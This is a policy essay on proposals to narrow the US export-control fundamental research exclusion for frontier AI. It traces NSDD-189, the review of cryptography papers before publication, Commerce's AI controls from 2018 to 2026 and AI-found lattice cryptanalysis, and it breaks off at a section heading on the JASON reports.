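# Proposals to narrow the fundamental research exclusion for frontier AI, and the case for openness

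## What the exclusion protects and four ways to narrow it

The fundamental research exclusion in United States export rules leaves the results of scientific research uncontrolled when the researchers intend to publish them. The relevant version for artificial intelligence is section 734.8 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. Arms fall under separate State Department rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which have their own definition of fundamental research.

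The policy behind the exclusion dates to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in 1985. Congressional committees, commissions and think tanks now argue that the exclusion lets China gain from American AI research. Some want to narrow it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the methods used to build them. Universities and JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, disagree because they see openness as a source of American strength. The effect of narrowing the exclusion depends on what it covers now, which is less than its name suggests.

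### When research needs a licence

Export rules can apply inside American laboratories. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national, BIS treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if nothing crosses a border. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guidance page from the physics laboratory at Stanford, lists reading a specification, discussing a design and hands-on training with controlled equipment as examples. According to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*, the rule does not cover US permanent residents or certain people protected by immigration law.

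Four questions decide whether a researcher needs a licence for such a release:

1. Is the technology on a control list?
2. Has someone already published it?
3. If not, did it arise from research whose results the researchers intend to publish?
4. Have the researchers accepted limits on the work for proprietary or national security reasons?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* first settles whether an item is "subject to the EAR", and only then whether it needs a licence. Starting from the Commerce Control List is more useful here because it shows when the exclusion makes a difference. Technology that is subject to the EAR but not on the list goes into a residual class called EAR99, and most transfers of it need no licence. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a law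 firm's briefing, names the recipient's nationality, institution and intended use as things that can still trigger a licence requirement. The exclusion changes nothing where no control would apply anyway, which is currently the case for much AI research because BIS has no general control on AI technology.

Publication takes technology out of the EAR. Technology counts as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it further, such as in a library, at an open conference, or on a public website. Sending a manuscript to a co-author or journal editor abroad also counts, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted. BIS has made two exceptions to this rule. Some encryption software stays under control after publication, and so do files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun or its frame. Section 734.8 has no such exception for any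 field of science.

The exclusion itself protects research before publication. It covers technology that "arises during, or results from" fundamental research, so it applies to drafts, group meetings and whiteboard discussions as well as the finished paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. According to the BIS *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies whether or not a journal ever accepts it.

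BIS also treats results as "intended to be published" to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them without restriction. On a natural reading, a laboratory trick that nobody writes up still qualifies, as long as the group is free to write it up. This matters for know-how, the practical skill that people gain by doing research and that the published paper does not convey.

Researchers most easily lose the exclusion by accepting limits on publication or on who can join the team. They can still accept a short delay to protect patent rights, a sponsor's check that the paper does not reveal the sponsor's own secrets, or a federal laboratory's usual clearance of its scientists' work. But they lose the exclusion if they accept a government right to withhold permission to publish or, as Berkeley Lab warns its staff, citizenship-based restrictions on the research team. Results qualify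 again once the restrictions expire or the other party lifts them. Deciding to keep results proprietary also brings them under the EAR. BIS refers to such a decision by a "researcher, institution or company", so the exclusion is open to firms as well as universities if they intend to publish.

The exclusion does not cover equipment or controlled inputs. Suppose a university group buys an etching machine for making chips, together with a manual that contains controlled technology, and uses them to develop a new process. A Chinese doctoral student can work on the process and discuss it freely, even if it matches an entry on the control list, because the group is free to publish it. The group may need a licence to show the student the manual, because the manufacturer's technology came from outside the project. Shipping the machine to Beijing would be an ordinary export of goods. If a sponsor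 obtains the right to veto publication, the process comes under the EAR until the sponsor gives up that right.

### The Corson panel and NSDD-189

The exclusion grew out of a Cold War debate in Washington over restraints on scientific communication, which Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* dates to a 1976 report of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. By 1982 officials were complaining openly that the Soviet Union was exploiting American science, and the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of the problem. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, chaired it.

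The result was the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Corson's panel accepted that there was a serious leak of technology and that a significant part of it had damaged national security. But among the cases of critical technology loss it examined closely, it found no documented example that came directly from open scientific communication. More of the loss came through legal equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and resale through third countries.

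Part of that reassurance was specific to the Soviet Union. The National Academies panel reasoned that Soviet weapons designers were conservative and that secrecy within the Soviet system kept new science from reaching them quickly. That kind of argument has to be made again for each rival, and the panel hardly considered China a rival. It noted that US policy at the time was to help China advance its industrial technology, and that observers generally thought China had limited ability to transfer such technology to its military.

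The panel sorted university research into three classes. By far the largest was work whose openness brought benefits that outweighed any near-term military gain to the Soviets, and this it wanted free of all restriction. A second class plainly called for classification, the formal system of government secrecy. Between them lay a small "gray area". Research belonged there only if it met four criteria together:

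- The technology was developing rapidly, with a short step from basic science to application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with controls as secure as its own.

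The panel's example was large-scale integrated circuits, where campus research could lead directly to manufacturing. The panel worried about know-how in this field, especially the "recipe" for turning a scientific principle into a product, which visitors learn by working alongside a research team for months.

The panel would allow two limits on research in the gray area, both by written agreement. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from participating directly in projects it supported, without closing classrooms or buildings to them. It could also ask to see certain manuscripts when they were submitted to a publisher, and would then have 60 days to seek changes. The university would keep the right to publish. The panel advised against using the EAR or ITAR for gray areas in government-funded university research.

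Three years later, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, cited the Corson study as background but dropped the gray area. Its policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, the mechanism is classification. Agencies must decide whether to classify research before they award a grant or contract, and must review their awards periodically afterwards. According to the panel, most universities would not do classified work and some would do it only off campus, so classifying a subject tends to remove it from the university.

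NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and from "industrial development, design, production, and product utilization", whose results organisations ordinarily restrict. In 1985, the drafters could think of these as different kinds of work done in different places. The current EAR definition drops the list of industrial activities and depends instead on what restrictions the researchers have accepted. It also does not require federal funding. The directive and the EAR exclusion overlap heavily, but they are separate instruments, so changing one would not automatically change the other.

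The directive ends by forbidding restrictions on unclassified, federally funded fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Export controls rest on a statute, currently the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress can therefore restrict unclassified research by law without anyone revoking NSDD-189, and a later president can withdraw the directive without asking Congress. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), which defended the directive, said that the EAR and ITAR "seem to be at odds" with its principles. The exception for statutes partly explains how they coexist. Scientists mostly welcomed the directive in 1985, though *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, found a loophole in the text and the accompanying memorandum to Cabinet officers.

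Later administrations kept the policy. After the attacks of September 2001, Condoleezza Rice (2001), then National Security Advisor, wrote to Harold Brown of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that NSDD-189 "shall remain in effect". She was announcing a review of export controls on basic research and promised only that the directive would hold in the meantime, though people often cite the letter as a plain reaffirmation.

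The second reaffirmation was firmer but covered only the Pentagon. In a memorandum of 24 May 2010, Ashton Carter, then an Under Secretary of Defense, told the military services that the department would not restrict the results of fundamental research unless it classified the work. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) noted that the memorandum was nearly identical to one from 2008 and that it was unclear why the department had repeated it.

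### Rewriting, barring, reviewing, listing

Proposals to narrow the exclusion for AI come in four kinds, and they act on different parts of this machinery.

Rewriting the definition means changing section 734.8 so that some research stops counting as fundamental even if the researchers intend to publish everything. BIS could do this by regulation, or Congress by statute. On its own, the change would have a limited effect. AI results that lost the exclusion would fall into EAR99 unless a list entry covered them, and most transfers would still need no licence. The main exception would be work with organisations on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence. The list includes some Chinese universities, and many of its entries cover everything subject to the EAR. The separate rule on published technology would also remain, so the new definition would affect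 results in the months before publication but not the published paper.

Barring certain partners keeps the definition of fundamental research but restricts who can collaborate on it, usually by withholding funding. In a summary of research security measures, the Association of American Universities (AAU) describes a provision of the defence authorisation act for 2025 that prohibits the Pentagon from funding universities that conduct fundamental research with institutions on its Section 1286 list. The list names foreign institutions and talent programmes that the Pentagon links to problematic activity. The AAU lists further requirements in the act for 2026. Such a bar applies whether or not the technology is on a control list, and whether or not the results are public.

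Under prepublication review, an official or expert checks a researcher's results before a journal publishes them. A contract clause can require this without any change to section 734.8. If researchers accept a government right to block the paper, their results no longer count as "intended to be published" until the government clears them. Until then, sharing any controlled technology in the results with foreign colleagues requires a licence. BIS still applies the exclusion to research that scientists voluntarily submit for government review, provided they release it consistently with the review and any resulting controls. The Corson panel's 60-day window was weaker than either, since the government could only ask for changes.

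Listing AI technology as controlled means adding an entry for it to the Commerce Control List. The entry would cover companies' unpublished methods. It would not affect fundamental research, because the exclusion removes the results of that research from the EAR before the list applies. But the definition of fundamental research would matter more, because AI research outside it could be subject to the new control. Combining a list entry with a rewritten definition would therefore be far stronger than either change alone.

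BIS does not appear to have rewritten the definition by December 2026. The text of section 734.8 in force in April 2026 dates from June 2016, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* brought several EAR terms closer to those in ITAR. BIS amended the surrounding part of the regulations on 19 November 2026, but the summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers advanced chips, overseas data centres and the repeal of an earlier framework for AI exports, and does not mention fundamental research. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's account, lists no change to the exclusion either. It reports that the rule removed the control-list entry for AI model weights, the numbers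 a trained model consists of, so the control list has most recently moved away from controlling AI itself. Mayer Brown found that the pressure on universities has come instead from funding conditions, disclosure duties and the vetting of foreign partners, and described NSDD-189 as still current.

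## Cryptography, where single results were reviewed before publication

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, was the main peacetime test of prepublication review in the United States. Until the mid-1970s, few researchers outside the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worked on the subject. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. Three researchers at MIT followed in 1977 with RSA, a scheme that still protects much of the internet. The NSA feared that foreign governments would read these papers and adopt codes it could not break.

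### From a warning letter to voluntary review

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that its cryptography papers and a conference planned for October might violate ITAR, which treated cryptographic equipment and technical data as munitions. Meyer signed the letter as a private member, but reporters soon found that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied asking for the letter, and a Senate inquiry accepted the denial.

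The IEEE told its authors that they were responsible for obtaining any clearance. Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman presented two students' papers at the conference while the students stood beside him. The government did not prosecute anyone.

In April 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on a cipher device. It acted under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets officials seal a patent application whose disclosure would harm national security, even if the inventor has never worked for the government. Davida faced up to two years in prison if he discussed his invention. His chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government lifted the order in June.

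The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wanted legal authority to review cryptography papers but agreed to talk to the researchers first. The American Council on Education, a universities' association, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members came mostly from the mathematical, computing and engineering societies, and the NSA's general counsel also took part. In February 1981 the group rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary trial:

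- Authors would send the NSA a manuscript at about the time they sent it to a journal.
- The NSA would ask for any changes promptly and explain them as far as secrecy allowed.
- If the author disagreed, a five-member committee with access to classified information would advise. The NSA would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three.
- The author and the journal could ignore the advice.

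Davida sat on the group and dissented. He argued that the NSA had not shown that open research did enough harm to justify restraint, and that businesses and citizens needed good cryptography to protect their data.

Some authors sent papers to the NSA during the 1980s, and the agency seldom asked for changes. It is hard to know whether the scheme protected anything, because a paper that an author quietly dropped would leave no trace. Its weakness showed in 1989, after Xerox sent the agency a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students from the 1977 conference. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, but someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

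Inman also tried to extend prepublication review beyond cryptography. In January 1982, by then deputy director of the CIA, he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that researchers in fields such as computing and lasers should accept voluntary review or expect Congress to impose something stricter. Scientists resisted. The Corson panel's 60-day window came closest to a general version, but NSDD-189 left it out.

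### The constitutional limit on compulsory review

The First Amendment limits the government's power to go beyond advice and block publication. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning an order or licensing rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court put a heavy burden on the government to justify one. An earlier ruling on film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), set conditions for licensing schemes. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time and, to keep a ban in place, must go to court and prove its case. The court must then rule promptly. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that ITAR failed this kind of test when officials applied it to the ideas of private cryptographers.

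Daniel Bernstein took the question to court in 1995. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department had told him that he needed an arms export licence to publish its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. During the case, the government moved most encryption from ITAR to the EAR, so the courts ended up judging the Commerce Department's rules.

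In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It found the licensing rules an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no court review. The majority stressed that it was not declaring all software to be speech.

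Later in 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people post publicly available encryption source code after notifying the government, and the rehearing never took place. A district judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. People still cite the withdrawn opinion as having freed source code, but it is not binding precedent.

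*Junger v. Daley* (2000) was a narrower ruling, but it is still good law. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department had told him that he could export a printed chapter containing a program but needed a licence to export the same program in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that courts must weigh what the code does when it runs, which suggests a more lenient test than the one for prior restraints. The judges sent the case back because the rules had changed, and no court later decided whether the controls were valid.

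Neither case settles how far the government could go with AI. A paper that explains a training method in prose and equations has a stronger claim to protection than working code, because a paper can't be run. The government could also seek review through funding agreements, since people can consent to it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publication. But in 1991 a federal court in Washington struck down a research contract clause that let a health official block Stanford from publishing preliminary findings. The government can attach some conditions to its funding, but courts may not uphold a vague power to veto the publication of university research.

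### The lattice papers of November 2026

The same questions arose again when AI systems began to find weaknesses in codes. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which rests on hard geometric problems and is meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal research version of its Claude model found the results. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three support the security of lattice systems.

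According to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026), Anthropic had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Several of those cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members serve in a personal capacity. The group became publicly known only on the weekend before the release, when an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, announced it. He then clarified that it was independent of the company. Otto's *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026) noted that the group's website did not explain how it chooses cases or whether it has any formal authority. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) described the group as reviewing the findings at Anthropic's encouragement.

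So the company that produced the results also chose to seek the review, and no public account mentions a right for the panel or the government to stop publication. This is closer to coordinated disclosure, the custom in computer security of warning those who can fix a flaw before announcing it, than to the NSA's scheme of 1981. Anthropic seems to have followed this custom earlier in the year. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The qtonicquantum newsletter *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* reports that HAWK's designers were told of the attack in June.

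The panel could measure the danger of the lattice attack. The underlying problems have a ring degree $n$, roughly the size of each structured block, and a rank $k$, roughly the number of blocks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$ for a fixed $k$, which grows far more slowly than an exponential. But the US standards fix $n$ at 256 and add security by raising $k$, so the attack does little to weaken them. The panel estimated that breaking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. It also urged AI companies to share more, including which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried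 to break them.

### The discoveries that nobody published

Two days later the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, resolved this on 3 December by describing a new and valid discovery about other algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels.

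OpenAI and Anthropic then said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not cracked that encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. According to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of Reuters reporting, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so, and Anthropic's work has been on hold since October. If that is right, Anthropic released the lattice papers during its own pause, which suggests that the government was willing to let some results be published but not others.

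The NSA is now considering firmer rules. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* lists security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limits on what commercial AI users can do to find weaknesses. Faisal also lists giving the NSA a first look at significant findings. Requiring researchers to show the agency a result would go further than the 1981 scheme, but not as far as requiring them to wait for permission. A power to hold papers indefinitely would face the objections that won Bernstein his case in 1999. If companies agree to a request voluntarily, there is no rule for a court to strike down.

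Anthropic could keep the fundamental research exclusion for its lattice drafts because it remained free to publish them, but a company that lets the NSA veto publication of a result could not keep it for that result. The Commerce Control List already covers technology for developing systems that defeat encryption, so the company might need a licence to discuss some of its findings with a foreign employee.

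### Where the comparison with AI methods fails

Cryptography suited review partly because the NSA knew of most of the people doing serious open work in 1981, whereas AI produces far more papers. The more important difference is that a single AI result is harder to assess. A cryptographer can ask which system an attack threatens and how many operations it needs, and the panel answered both questions within two weeks. A method for training AI models has no comparable figure. Its value depends on the user's computing power and the other methods it is combined with, and many small gains can matter more than any one of them. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper mainly about machine translation, so a security reviewer would have had little reason to stop it.

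Delaying publication is also less useful in AI than in cryptography. When researchers hold back an attack on a cipher, its users can replace the cipher in the meantime, which makes later publication safer. With a better training method, there is no flaw to fix during the delay. Holding the method back may preserve an American lead for a while, but only if rivals do not find or steal it, and there is no obvious date when the reason for secrecy ends.

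Even in cryptography, it is getting harder to define which papers a review should cover. CIRG mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. The refutation is a result in theoretical computer science, so a scheme that reviewed only cryptography papers could have missed it.

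In the 1970s the NSA worried about what foreign governments would gain from open cryptography, but it now urges the operators of America's most sensitive networks to adopt cryptographic algorithms that academics designed and tried to break in public. This is another reason for caution, because reviewers who look for harm to their own mission can undervalue benefits that arrive years later and go to other people.

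Some AI findings resemble a broken cipher, such as a technique that strips the safeguards from a particular model or a flaw that exposes its weights to theft. Short, voluntary review makes sense for these because an identifiable victim can test the claim and work on a fix. But the proposals to narrow the exclusion mostly concern methods for building more capable models, and a reviewer of those methods would have to forecast how a whole field will develop.

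## Commerce's attempts to control AI itself, 2018 to 2026

BIS faces a similar forecasting problem when it decides which AI technology belongs on the Commerce Control List, and it has not solved the problem in eight years. In 2018 it asked for advice on controlling nearly every branch of AI. It controlled one kind of image software in 2020 and added an entry for the weights of the largest models in 2025, but it never enforced that entry and removed it in November 2026. So if the exclusion alone were narrowed, most unpublished AI methods would still not require a licence.

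### The 2018 notice and what came of it

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told Commerce to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security and to control their export. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by asking for advice in *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), a notice of 19 November that named 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. The 11 examples under AI covered nearly all of the field, including neural networks and deep learning, reinforcement learning, computer vision, language processing, planning, cloud services and AI chips.

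The notice expressly excluded fundamental research, but universities still objected. In Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research*, Stanford's director of export compliance, Steve Eisner, said that top research universities refuse export-controlled work because they want every student to be able to take part. Companies pay for a lot of university research and bring their own technology to it. If that technology went on the control list, universities would have to reject the projects or exclude some foreign students from them. Christian Troncoso of BSA, a software industry association, shared the worry on behalf of companies, which rely on university research for new products.

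Others doubted that BIS could control such things at all. Kelsey Atherton, writing for the defence news site C4ISRNET, pointed out that several of the AI examples were as much mathematical concepts as distinct technologies. Google had used an open-source library to build its image-recognition tool for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Axios that export controls can prolong an American lead in technologies that are hard to replicate. But much of the AI on the list was not hard to replicate, because researchers had already published the methods and often the code.

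The law also required BIS, before controlling an emerging technology, to consider foreign development of it, how controls would affect American work on it, and whether they would keep it from spreading. Any control BIS then imposed had to require a licence at least for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, so BIS could not choose a milder one. A broad entry for deep learning would therefore have required American companies to get licences before sharing unpublished methods with their own Chinese engineers.

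After complaints that 30 days was too short, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the comment period to 10 January 2019. It never adopted the broad AI entry. In January 2020 it imposed a control only on software specially designed to train neural networks to find objects in satellite images and similar geospatial data. The software had to combine several specific features, including a graphical interface for picking out examples, so an ordinary image-recognition program fell outside the definition. BIS required a licence for every destination except Canada, but used a temporary class of list entry that lapses unless renewed.

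### CSET's case for controlling machines

*Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, advised against new controls on general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms, and datasets without military use. It argued that such controls were unlikely to work and could hurt American companies and damage the government's relations with AI researchers. CSET saw more value in controlling militarily sensitive data and software for specific sensitive applications, but thought existing rules largely covered them.

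Its preferred target was the equipment that makes AI chips. Building these machines takes rare expertise, and the few companies that can do it are based in a small number of democracies allied with the United States. Those governments can refuse to export the large machines a chip factory needs, but it is harder to stop an algorithm from leaving the country in an email or a conference talk.

CSET also warned against restricting chips before the equipment for making them, because China would then have a reason to build its own chip industry and could still buy the machines to do it. From October 2022, BIS expanded its controls on both advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which was close to this advice.

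CSET wrote before general-purpose language models became powerful, and its categories fit them poorly. The weights of such a model are neither an untrained algorithm nor software for one sensitive application. They are easier to control than an idea because they can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and few companies hold the most valuable ones, but a thief can still copy the file.

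### The 2025 entry for model weights

BIS tried to control model weights in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in January 2025 at the end of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created list entry 4E091 for the weights of models trained with $10^{26}$ or more computational operations. The entry did not cover training methods.

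For an ordinary language model, a common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, or fragment of text, and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with one trillion parameters reaches $10^{26}$ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the time, manages roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second in training, so such a run would occupy about 32,000 of them for three months. Few if any university groups could pay for that. Even without the fundamental research exclusion, the entry would have applied almost entirely to companies.

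A company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any other country. According to *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, BIS would have presumed approval for 18 close allies and denial for everyone else. The 18 did not include friendly countries such as Switzerland, Israel and India. BIS exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies based in the favoured countries, so it did not try to keep those companies' foreign researchers away from the weights.

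BIS also tried to stop developers from avoiding the rule by training abroad. According to the National Law Review, the entry applied to weights produced in foreign data centres with controlled chips, much as older rules apply to goods made in foreign factories with American machinery. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* told cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign when certain foreign-owned customers wanted help training a model of this size.

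Published weights were exempt, because published technology is not subject to the EAR. BIS made an exception for some models that developers derived from published ones with a lot of further training. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published model. The rule therefore covered weights that companies already wanted to keep secret, and a company could have escaped the licence requirement by posting its weights online, where anyone in China could download them.

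### The threshold against the models of 2026

The $10^{26}$-operation threshold in entry 4E091 would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train them. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

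This evidence comes from one company, and "most" could still mean that a few very large models would have crossed the threshold. But any fixed threshold lets through stronger models each year, because developers need fewer operations to reach a given capability as algorithms improve. The exemption for closed models weaker than the best published one would have narrowed the entry further as published models improved.

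Enforcement would also have depended on the companies' own figures. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had typically been too high, so an official relying on those estimates could have wrongly concluded that the entry covered certain models.

BIS could measure the finished model instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies set common limits on their own development using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan supports shared measures but notes that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. An export threshold based on loss alone would also not account for what models learn in that stage.

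### Eighteen months on the books without enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can then vote to overturn them. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, held that the refusal to enforce was final and was a rule that Commerce should have submitted. The planned rescission was not yet final, because Commerce had not taken the steps to carry it out.

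Commerce argued that it was only explaining how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO replied that agencies may set priorities or postpone penalties while leaving a legal duty in force. Commerce had gone further by telling its staff to disregard an entire regulation for everyone it covered. Commerce had also predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made the decision hard to describe as a purely internal matter.

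The decision put exporters in an awkward position, though it did not force Commerce to enforce anything. The law firm Pillsbury warned them that the rule remained legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case. Companies also asked whether an older licence requirement for chips still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different section of the EAR and Commerce was not enforcing that rule. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied for companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, wherever they operate (Holland & Knight, 2026).

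The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, so GAO's description of it as codified is out of date. The rescission is an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. BIS removed the entry for model weights, though Morrison Foerster notes that the agency kept a few parts of the old rule, including the worldwide reach of its controls on chips made abroad with American technology.

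### What the control list covers in December 2026

The controls that remain mostly concern the hardware behind AI and the knowledge needed to make it.

| Item | Specific control? | Effect of the fundamental research exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips and servers | Yes | None, because they are goods |
| Advanced chip-making equipment | Yes | None, because it is goods |
| Unpublished technology for designing or making these items | Yes | Frees results that researchers intend to publish, but not a manufacturer's manuals |
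| Unpublished weights of frontier models | No, since November 2026 | Small, because most transfers need no licence anyway |
| Unpublished training methods for general-purpose AI | No | Small, for the same reason |
| Published papers, code and weights | Generally none | None, because a separate rule frees published technology |

Even the controls on chips can allow some exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. In November BIS tightened the rules on renting chips in foreign data centres. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the earlier gap in those rules to a 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network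 was not subject to the EAR.

BIS now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to a Chinese-owned company. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At the training speed assumed above, they would need about ten years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. BIS is therefore restricting access to computing power at a much smaller scale than that of the training runs whose weights it once wanted to control.

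BIS has long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided they cannot download it or receive controlled technology. On that view, entry 4E091 would have restricted copies of a model's weights but still let foreign users query the model over the internet.

Even without a list entry for AI, Commerce can act against particular military uses and customers, and in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models temporarily. But for everyday work on campus, the exclusion currently matters more to chip engineers than to AI researchers. When BIS introduced a licence requirement for advanced chip technology in 2022, it exempted deemed exports, but older national security controls on chip-making technology still apply to Chinese nationals in American laboratories. Under a narrower definition of fundamental research,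 some of their unpublished work could require licences.

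## The JASON reports of 2019 and 2024

In February 2019, a few weeks after comments closed on BIS's notice about emerging technologies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked JASON a similar question: which areas of fundamental research, if any, needed more control. NSF pays for basic research, mostly at universities, and security officials and members of Congress had complained that China was taking unfair advantage of it.

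In December 2019, JASON advised NSF not to control whole areas of research. When Congress prompted a second study four years later, JASON again refused to draw up a list of fields, but it accepted that a few individual projects might need restrictions.

### Whom JASON heard in 2019

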